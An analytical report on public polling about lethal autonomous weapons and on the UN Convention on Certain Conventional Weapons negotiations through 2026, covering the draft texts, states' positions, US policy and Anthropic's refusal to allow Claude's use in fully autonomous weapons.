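This sample was no more representative than ORI's. Moshkina and Arkin advertised in robotics newsletters, at conferences and in magazines such as *The Economist*, and more than half of the respondents had worked in robotics research. When they e-mailed 268 state legislators in Georgia and Oregon, 13 replied. Many of the people who dropped out did so just as the questions about lethal robots began, and the researchers suspected that the subject made them uncomfortable. If so, the people who finished were probably more accepting of lethal robots than the whole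 group that started.

The wording also removed one of the main objections, because respondents judged a robot that kills "in a manner consistent with the existing laws of war". Whether a robot could do that was, and still is, in dispute. Their answers show that many people would still object to a robot that obeyed the law.

### Larger polls

Ipsos, a polling company, has put the same question to much larger samples three times, the last two for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. It described autonomous weapons and asked how people felt about their use in war. Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries* (2019) reports that opposition was 56% in January 2017 and 61% in late 2018. Its *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021) reports that opposition was still 61% in the third survey, which covered 28 countries. In both later surveys, 66%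 of opponents said machines should not be allowed to kill, and just over half said the weapons would be unaccountable.

Opposition appeared stable between the last two surveys but may have fallen slightly, because the third survey included people aged 65 to 74, whom the second had left out, and opposition rose with age. Opposition also varied widely by country. In 2018, 78% of Turkish respondents were opposed but only 37% of Indian respondents, and by the third survey India had a majority in favour. In India, China, Russia and several other countries, the respondents were more urban, educated or affluent than the population. With that qualification, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots could point to majorities against the weapons in Russia, Britain, the United States, China and Israel, five of the countries most active in developing them.

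Most of the newer polls are American, and their questions differ. In 2025 Gallup asked whether the United States should develop autonomous weapons (Vigers and Lall, *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*). In March 2026 Quinnipiac University asked a random sample by telephone about the military using AI to select targets (*The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). That same month Americans for Responsible Innovation asked whether AI weapons should ever be allowed to decide on their own to kill (*National Tracking Poll*, 2026).

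| Question | In favour (%) | Against (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Use of autonomous weapons in war (Ipsos, third survey) | 21 | 61 |
| US development of autonomous weapons (Gallup) | 39 | 48 |
| The same, if other nations develop them first (Gallup) | 53 | 32 |
| Military use of AI to select targets (Quinnipiac) | 36 | 51 |
| AI weapons ever deciding alone to kill (Americans for Responsible Innovation) | 29 | 57 |

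The people Gallup polled may not have changed their minds, although Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) presented the result that way. Someone can think a weapon is bad for the world and support a treaty that stops everyone from having it, yet still not want her country to be the only one without it. In a poll from ten European countries published by Human Rights Watch (2019), almost three quarters of respondents wanted their governments to work for such a treaty. A government that quotes only the 53% leaves out the possibility that those people would prefer nobody to have the weapons.

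Quinnipiac's question covers a system that suggests a target for an officer to approve, so it isn't really about autonomous weapons. The poll also found the opposite age pattern to Ipsos's poll. The youngest adults opposed the system by 69% to 24%, while the oldest supported it by 47% to 32%. The polls differ in country, year and question, any of which could explain the opposite patterns.

People also answer differently when they can separate developing a weapon from using it. In *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), a poll published by the think tank ITIF, 49% favoured researching AI-controlled weapons without deploying them and 21% favoured deployment.

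The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) ran a poll during a public dispute over whether the Pentagon could use Anthropic's AI in fully autonomous weapons. 75% agreed that decisions about lethal force should involve meaningful human judgement, and 29% said that AI weapons should sometimes be allowed to decide alone, so at least a few respondents must have agreed with both. They may have wanted human judgement as the rule, with exceptions, or they may not have thought about it much. Few Americans were following the subject closely. Mother Jones' *Killer AI is already here* (2026) cites a YouGov survey in which 8% had heard "a lot" about the military's use of AI in the war with Iran.

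The best recent comparison is *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), for which Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI, three lethal and three not. In each group of three, the AI advised people in one use, acted with a human in the loop in another, and acted alone in the third. Support was lower for lethal uses and fell as automation increased, and fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country.

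Jungherr and colleagues also asked whether respondents rejected, on principle, machines making life-and-death decisions. Those who did were less supportive of fully autonomous lethal force but, on the whole, no less supportive of military AI in general. People who saw benefits in AI supported its military use more. So did people who saw greater risks in it, which the researchers had not expected. They suggested that some people regard military AI as a strategic necessity because they see AI as dangerous. That would also help explain Gallup's result.

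### Does the question measure the weapon or its purpose?

The political scientist Michael Horowitz thought that the early polls exaggerated opposition because they asked about autonomous weapons "in a vacuum". In experiments in 2015, he gave some Americans only a bare description of the weapons and told others about their benefits, such as protecting American sailors and bases from attack more effectively than other options. Opposition fell when respondents heard about such benefits. Carpenter objected that his scenarios favoured the weapons, and that a balanced study would also have described the drawbacks.

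Millar and Moon had a more basic objection, which they explained with four sample questions. Each asks whether your government should develop and use something:

- (A) autonomous weapon systems;
- (B) autonomous weapon systems, to guard against terrorism;
- (C) phased cyclotrons, to guard against terrorism;
- (D) autonomous weapon systems, to kill the family members of known terrorists.

Hardly anyone knows what a phased cyclotron is, but people can still answer C because they have views about terrorism. They can answer B the same way, without thinking about autonomy. Most people would reject D because it describes a crime, whatever the weapon. Comparing B with D therefore shows what people think of two purposes and very little about what they think of the technology. Millar and Moon thought newspapers had already confused the two. The Washington Post concluded that Americans love drones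 after a 2012 poll found support for drone strikes on terrorist suspects, but the respondents may just have wanted the suspects killed.

People who know nothing about autonomous weapons may answer Question A by remembering a film, a problem Horowitz had also noticed. Millar and Moon called this effect "Terminator Bias", and their remedy was to describe the technology neutrally instead of stating a purpose.

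They also worried about two psychological effects of stating a purpose. One is *emotional priming*, in which a feeling about one thing influences a judgement about another. In an experiment by Lerner and colleagues, people who had watched a bully beat up a teenager wanted harsher punishment for a careless person in an unrelated case. A question that mentions terrorists might make people angry enough to approve of any weapon. The other is *anthropomorphic framing*, which leads people to think of a machine as if it were human. Darling asked people to crush a small bug-like robot with a mallet, and they hesitated longer if she had first told them a story about it, such as that it had a name and liked to play. Saying that a weapon "guards" or "protects" might lead people to feel some of the sympathy for it that they feel for a soldier.

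Millar and Moon admitted that nobody had shown how much these effects matter in weapons polls. One survey, by Carpenter, suggests they can be small. She randomly assigned some people to read about "robotic weapons" and "fully autonomous weapons", and others to read about "lethal robots" and "killer robots". The wording made no difference to their answers.

They also applied their standard more strictly to other people's surveys than to ORI's, which they had helped to design and analyse. They listed "decision-makers" among the roles that can make a robot seem human, yet ORI repeatedly told its respondents that an autonomous weapon "makes the decision" to use lethal force. They criticised Moshkina and Arkin for asking about human soldiers first, because this might lead people to imagine the robot as a soldier. But Moshkina and Arkin had randomly assigned people to one of two versions of their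 survey, and one version reversed the order.

### What the designs can show

Stating a weapon's purpose in a poll question does no harm if the pollster also asks about a different weapon with the same purpose. In a hypothetical example, a pollster randomly divides respondents into four groups and asks each group one question.

| In favour (invented data) | No purpose given | To protect sailors from attack |
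|---|---|---|
| Remotely operated weapon | 60% | 80% |
| Autonomous weapon | 40% | 60% |

Telling people what the weapons are for raises support for either weapon by 20 points, and autonomy lowers support by 20 points whether or not people are told. The purpose therefore doesn't reduce the objection to autonomy, although the bottom row alone could suggest that it does. If the purpose had overcome that objection, the last figure would be 80% instead of 60%. The scenarios that Millar and Moon quote from Horowitz concern only the bottom row. They can show that support for autonomous weapons is conditional, which is useful for predicting politics, but not whether people have stopped minding that a machine decides.

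As Millar and Moon conceded, Horowitz's claim that the weapon would be more effective than the alternatives is different, because it compares the technology with others. People who change their answer after hearing it were objecting at least partly to the results they expected. According to Jungherr and colleagues, later work by Horowitz and Maxey found some opponents with a moral conviction about keeping humans in charge and others whose view depended on how well the weapons worked. A single percentage for "opposition" therefore combines people who object for different reasons.

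People's answers are more consistent across polls when they compare weapons than when they say whether they support or oppose autonomous ones. ORI's volunteers, Moshkina and Arkin's soldiers and researchers, and Jungherr's respondents in nine countries all preferred a weapon under human control to one without it. This preference supports requiring human control more than it supports banning the development of autonomous weapons, on which Americans in particular are divided. None of these polls established how much control people want. A pollster could describe an officer who has ten seconds to approve each target on a computer's list and ask whether that is enough control. Millar and Moon hoped the public would help define meaningful human control, but it won't have done so until someone asks a question like this.

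### ORI at the United Nations

On 13 November 2015, four days after ORI released its report, Moon presented the results in Geneva at the annual meeting of states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The treaty restricts weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. The delegates had to decide whether and how to discuss autonomous weapons the following year.

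Moon gave them the main percentages and invoked the Martens Clause. Robohub's *Open Roboethics initiative delivers statement to United Nations CCW* (2015) prints her speech in full. She said that scholars had not agreed on a definition of "public conscience", and that it would be wrong to treat one survey as an accurate measure of it. But she argued that states could not follow the dictates of the public conscience without listening to the public, and called for more international research, especially outside English-speaking countries.

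That is a reasonable case for counting opinion as evidence without letting it decide. She was less careful when she concluded that "the public" was reluctant to endorse the weapons. Her sample could not show that, although the larger Ipsos polls later suggested it. The data also largely excluded people in the places where armies are most likely to use these weapons, who have the strongest claim to be heard.

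The states agreed to hold another informal meeting of experts in April 2016, like the one they had held that year. There is no sign that the survey influenced their decision.

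## What have states agreed about human control of weapons?

Eleven years after Moon spoke in Geneva, governments were still meeting there to discuss how much of an attack a machine may carry out by itself. An attack includes three tasks that people can delegate. The weapon *identifies* an object as a possible target, for example by matching a radar signal to a stored pattern. It *selects* a target from those it has found and *engages* it, usually by firing at it or flying into it. Whoever switches the weapon on has decided what kind of thing it may attack. But as the Turkish news site Anews points out, that person may not know which target it will strike, or when and where.

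### What machines already do

Some weapons have done all three tasks for decades. Phalanx, a gun that American warships have carried since 1980, finds incoming missiles by radar and, in its automatic mode, fires at them without human approval. Sailors can stop it, but may have only seconds to do so. Israel's Harpy, a flying bomb, searches an area for enemy radar and dives into the transmitter. Both weapons look for a signal that few civilian objects give off.

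It is harder to establish what newer drones do. In 2021 a United Nations panel reported that drones had hunted down retreating soldiers in Libya, and that one model, the Turkish Kargu-2, could attack without a data link to its operator. The panel did not show that a Kargu-2 had selected any of its victims, though many newspapers announced the first killing by an autonomous weapon. In Ukraine, some drones steer themselves for the last part of the flight so that they can still reach the target if the radio link is jammed, but a pilot chooses the target beforehand.

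Activists say that armed drones able to strike independently have already been used in some conflicts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). They may well be right, but the claim is hard to confirm. The wreckage looks much the same whether a pilot or a program chose the target, and armies have reasons both to boast about their software and to hide what it does. Anews notes that public information often doesn't show how far humans were involved in a particular attack.

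### The Convention and who may speak

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons dates from 1980 and has separate protocols for different weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers. It has 128 parties, including all the major military powers, according to *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, on the Dutch government site Netherlands and You. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. This veto encourages powerful states to take part, but it also lets them stop any rule they dislike.

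Experts met informally from 2014 to 2016, and a formal group of governmental experts began work in 2017. In 2019 the parties endorsed the group's guiding principles, which appear in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. By the Review Conference of 2021, a majority of the parties wanted curbs on these weapons. The Seattle Times' *Killer robots aren’t science fiction; a push to ban them is growing* reported that the United States and Russia were among those opposed, and that the conference produced only a vague statement. In 2023 the parties gave the expert group the more definite job of writing "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be a treaty. The group met for 30 days over the next three years under a Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch.

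Only the parties decide, but others may speak as observers. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, describes an online session that the chair held in January 2026 for observers, including states outside the Convention, international organisations and civil society groups. The most influential observer is probably the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a special role in promoting the laws of war. In September 2026, when the parties prepared for that year's Review Conference, the ICRC spoke after all the governments, followed by a peace group, a youth group and an institute that studies negotiation.

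Observers can speak only in meetings that admit them and leave time for debate. The parties' 2025 annual meeting was first scheduled for three days but lasted 31 minutes, and delegates skipped the general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group. After the 2026 Review Conference, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots complained that states had shut observers out of many discussions.

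### The draft of December 2025

The expert group worked from a draft that the chair kept revising. The 18 December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon counts even if a person has set the parameters of its targets, for instance by telling it to attack only tanks. It also counts even if its user means only to injure people or destroy equipment.

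The draft prohibits using such a weapon in three cases:

- if it is inherently indiscriminate, causes unnecessary suffering or otherwise can't be used lawfully;
- if its effects in an attack cannot be "anticipated and limited" as the laws of war require;
- if the attack is aimed at civilians or civilian objects.

The bans on unlawful weapons and on attacking civilians add little, because existing law already forbids both, whatever weapon an army uses. The ban on unpredictable effects also comes from existing law, but it is more useful to an engineer. A weapon could pass all its tests and still violate this ban if nobody can predict what it will do in a town where it hasn't been tested.

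The draft then requires "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists measures that states *should* take to secure it. In an invented example of how these measures might work, an officer wants to stop tanks from reaching a bridge and has six drones that can find and attack tanks by themselves.

- She or someone else in a responsible chain of command assesses whether the attack is lawful, and gives due regard to ethics.
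- She limits the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. Her drones may attack only tanks, on two kilometres of road, for 20 minutes, and no more than six times.
- The software may not significantly change the mission by itself. If the drones find no tanks, they may not start attacking lorries or search the next valley unless a person intervenes.
- She can deactivate the drones in time, or they disable themselves.
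- The drones stay inside a defined perimeter and attack only military objects.

The limit on time matters because an attack could otherwise rest on old information. A scout has just told the officer that there are no civilians on the road, but two hours later there might be a bus. Limits on time and area keep the machine's choices within the situation that the officer judged.

But the draft contains no numbers. Another officer could let her drones operate across a whole province for a week and call that appropriate to the context. One reason to leave numbers out is that a weapon hunting submarines in an empty ocean can safely have more time and space than one hunting tanks in a suburb. Even so, the army using the weapon will usually be the first to judge whether its own limits were tight enough.

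### What the final report left out

By July 2026 the draft had become stricter in one respect, requiring these weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, according to ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). Negotiators removed much of this requirement in the last two days of talks.

On 3 September the chair removed a paragraph against making, acquiring or transferring autonomous weapons that can't be used lawfully, and left the subject to possible future negotiations. He explained, in a transcript published as the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), that some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken duties that states already had. The next day, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*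 (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported that the two countries' objections might prevent any agreement. That evening the chair stopped the clock so that the meeting could officially finish on 4 September, and the group adopted its report during the night.

The table compares the December draft with the adopted report. The details of the adopted report come from delegates' descriptions the following week, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, and from a summary by Human Rights Watch (2026).

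| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Report, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A definition of these weapons | Yes | Yes, with changes |
| Restrictions on weapons that can't comply with the laws of war | Yes | Yes |
| A ban on use if nobody can anticipate and limit the effects | Yes | No |
| A call not to make or transfer unlawful weapons | Yes | No |
| The human role | "Human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgement" |
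| Measures to secure that role | A detailed list | Only some of them |
| Human approval before the machine significantly changes its mission | Yes | No |
| Legal review after a weapon is modified | Yes | No |
| Ethical considerations | Yes | No |
| Measures against bias | Yes | Yes |
| Responsibility stays with people | Yes | Yes |

Austria said that important paragraphs were missing and that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch named Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weaker wording. Brazil objected to the removal of the terms predictability, reliability and traceability, which it said every earlier version had included. That was an overstatement, because the December draft did not use them, but the summer's drafts did, and the terms had wide support.

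Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement from the start of that week, urged states to attach the word "human" to both "judgement" and "control". The phrase that delegates used afterwards explicitly attaches it only to "judgement". This may matter because an army could try to argue that a technical safeguard, such as software that keeps a drone inside a boundary, supplies the control.

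The wording on understanding also changed. Under the December draft, states should ensure that the people responsible for a weapon understood its capabilities and limits. On 3 September the chair explained that understanding is difficult to ensure, so the new text called only for it to be possible. The philosophical condition of tracing also requires only that a person be *able* to understand. For the officer, though, being able to read the manual is a poor substitute for having read it.

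The definition is the report's clearest achievement, because states had failed to agree on one for years. Another United Nations transcript records how the chair interpreted it shortly before adoption. On that reading, whether a system falls under the definition depends on what it can do, regardless of what its designers intended it for. A gun like Phalanx therefore seems to count even when its crew is using it manually. The chair also distinguished between a group of targets that people have chosen, such as one particular formation, and a category from which the machine chooses. A drone that may attack any tank it finds is choosing from a category, so it falls under the definition.

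States agreed on the report's wording but still disagreed about its purpose. The same evening, Türkiye stated for the record that the report created no new legal obligations, that "control and human judgment" did not mean constant human control, and that the work should not be a step towards a treaty.

The chair called the outcome monumental, and Germany called it excellent given how far apart the delegations had been. It is a real advance on the vague statement of 2021. But the ICRC was right that it mostly recalls general principles, when developers and soldiers need specific guidance. The report establishes that the officer at the bridge must exercise judgement and remains responsible, but it says much less about how she should limit her drones.

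### Two more years

By September, 76 states supported negotiations on binding rules, and 70 of them were parties to the Convention, according to Human Rights Watch. The Review Conference, which the parties hold every five years, met in Geneva from 16 November. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaigning organisations asked the conference to allow one year to negotiate a protocol. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed starting negotiations.

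After talks that ran through the night, the conference ended on 21 November without an agreement to start formal negotiations. It gave the expert group two more years to "elaborate" an instrument on how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, and in 2028 the group will recommend whether the instrument should be binding. Yeni Şafak, a Turkish newspaper, reports that some delegations refused to accept the word "negotiate". Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia had blocked formal negotiations. Other reports also name the United States. Much of the bargaining took place in private, so it is difficult to say how much each country contributed to the outcome.

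More than 100 states wanted a treaty, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on *The Guardian*. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots put the number at more than 95. LB.ua listed Ukraine among the countries that supported or would accept a protocol, even though a country at war has more reason than most to want weapons that work when the radio link fails.

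The month before, in October, an even larger group of states voted in New York for a resolution calling on states to negotiate an instrument. The United Nations General Assembly's disarmament committee approved it with 163 in favour, according to an ICRC count reported by Anews. The General Assembly votes by majority, so no country could block the resolution, but the resolution doesn't oblige any state to negotiate.

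Izumi Nakamitsu, the United Nations' head of disarmament, called the November decision a significant achievement and said the path to a binding instrument was still open. The UN secretary-general had wanted negotiations concluded by the end of 2026. The decision gives the experts the task of writing an instrument and a date for recommending its legal form, but any party will still be able to object in 2028.

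### Is existing law enough?

In September, Russia told the other parties that the laws of war already apply fully to weapons that use AI and that it saw no convincing argument for more restrictions. It accepted that humans must control these weapons but wanted each state to decide how. Like Arkin, it argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war.

The United States also opposed binding rules, according to the Swiss broadcaster that Yeni Şafak cites, but the US statement in September was more guarded. Its delegate praised the agreement on control and human judgement, asked for several more years of expert work on how existing law applies, and suggested that states share how they implement it. The delegate did not claim that existing law is sufficient, but a country that always wants more study before it negotiates will in practice keep that law until the study ends.

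The case for relying on existing law is reasonable. An army that deliberately bombs a market commits a crime whether a pilot or a program picked the target, and a treaty that describes today's technology may soon be out of date. India raised the further concern that a framework might hinder legitimate research and peaceful uses.

But general rules leave a lot to the judgment of the government that wants the weapon. The Convention's parties recognised this in 1995, when they adopted a protocol against lasers designed to blind people permanently, even though the laws of war already forbade weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. The protocol lets people object to such a laser without first arguing about how much suffering is necessary. A rule that autonomous weapons may not change their own missions would similarly avoid arguments about whether a particular change was lawful.

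Singapore had a different doubt, that a treaty would hardly be effective if the states that build and use these weapons stayed out of it. Supporters could point to the ban on anti-personnel mines, which governments negotiated outside the Convention in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined, yet many other countries gave up their mines. But a treaty that binds only one side is hard to keep when war looks close, and five countries that border Russia have recently left the mine ban.

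Campaigners have suggested negotiating in the General Assembly if the Convention fails. South Africa, which wants a negotiating mandate, warned that moving the talks might deepen divisions. The choice is difficult because a treaty without the major powers would leave out the countries most likely to use the weapons, but those powers may never consent to a treaty that forbids anything they want to do.

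### Weapons that target people

The ICRC wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that people trigger by being present, coming close or touching them, and weapons whose stored target descriptions represent people. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots also wants to ban weapons that target people, and weapons that humans cannot meaningfully control. Human Rights Watch agrees about banning weapons that target people, but was willing to leave the issue until negotiations began. Neither the December draft nor the July draft contained a ban on weapons that target people.

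Soldiers may lawfully kill enemy soldiers, so this position can seem odd. It would allow a drone to destroy a tank, which will probably kill the crew, but not to shoot an infantryman standing beside the tank.

The ICRC is mainly concerned about mistakes. It finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which an autonomous weapon could attack people without a serious risk of hitting civilians or wounded or surrendering soldiers. A tank has a distinctive shape and civilians rarely drive one, but a man with a rifle may be a soldier, a farmer or a soldier about to surrender. The ICRC also fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals would get hold of weapons built to recognise people, whereas most of them would have little use for a weapon that only recognises warships.

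For weapons aimed at objects, it would restrict attacks to things that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and military radars. It gives the example of a civilian bus that an army borrows to carry troops, which these weapons could not attack. The bus is a lawful target while the troops are using it, but it may be full of ordinary passengers again by the time the weapon strikes.

These reasons don't depend on the disputed argument from dignity. The reason about mistakes would weaken if a machine could recognise surrender better than a frightened conscript can, but nobody has shown this in a real battle.

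### American policy and Anthropic's limits

Without a treaty, much depends on national policy. The American defence department's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires weapon designs to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the directive exempts some supervised systems that defend ships and bases, and the department can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The word "appropriate" is as open to interpretation here as "context-appropriate" was in Geneva. A later defence secretary can also rewrite the directive without consulting any other country.

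Companies that supply the software can also set limits. In early 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, refused to let the department use it for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The department wanted to be free to use the model for any lawful purpose. Anthropic argued that current AI models are too unreliable to run autonomous weapons, but did not claim that such weapons are always wrong. The department responded by labelling the company a risk to its supply chain, and Anthropic went to court. According to WILPF, a women's peace organisation, the dispute put autonomous weapons at the centre of public attention a few weeks before the expert group met in March.

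The department had a point about authority, since few people would want a firm to decide during a war which attacks an army may make. But Anthropic was refusing to supply its product for work it thought the product could not do safely, and we normally expect that of a manufacturer. "Any lawful purpose" is also a weak limit while states disagree about what the law requires of these weapons. However, a company's refusal covers only its own model, and an army that objects to the terms can look for another supplier.
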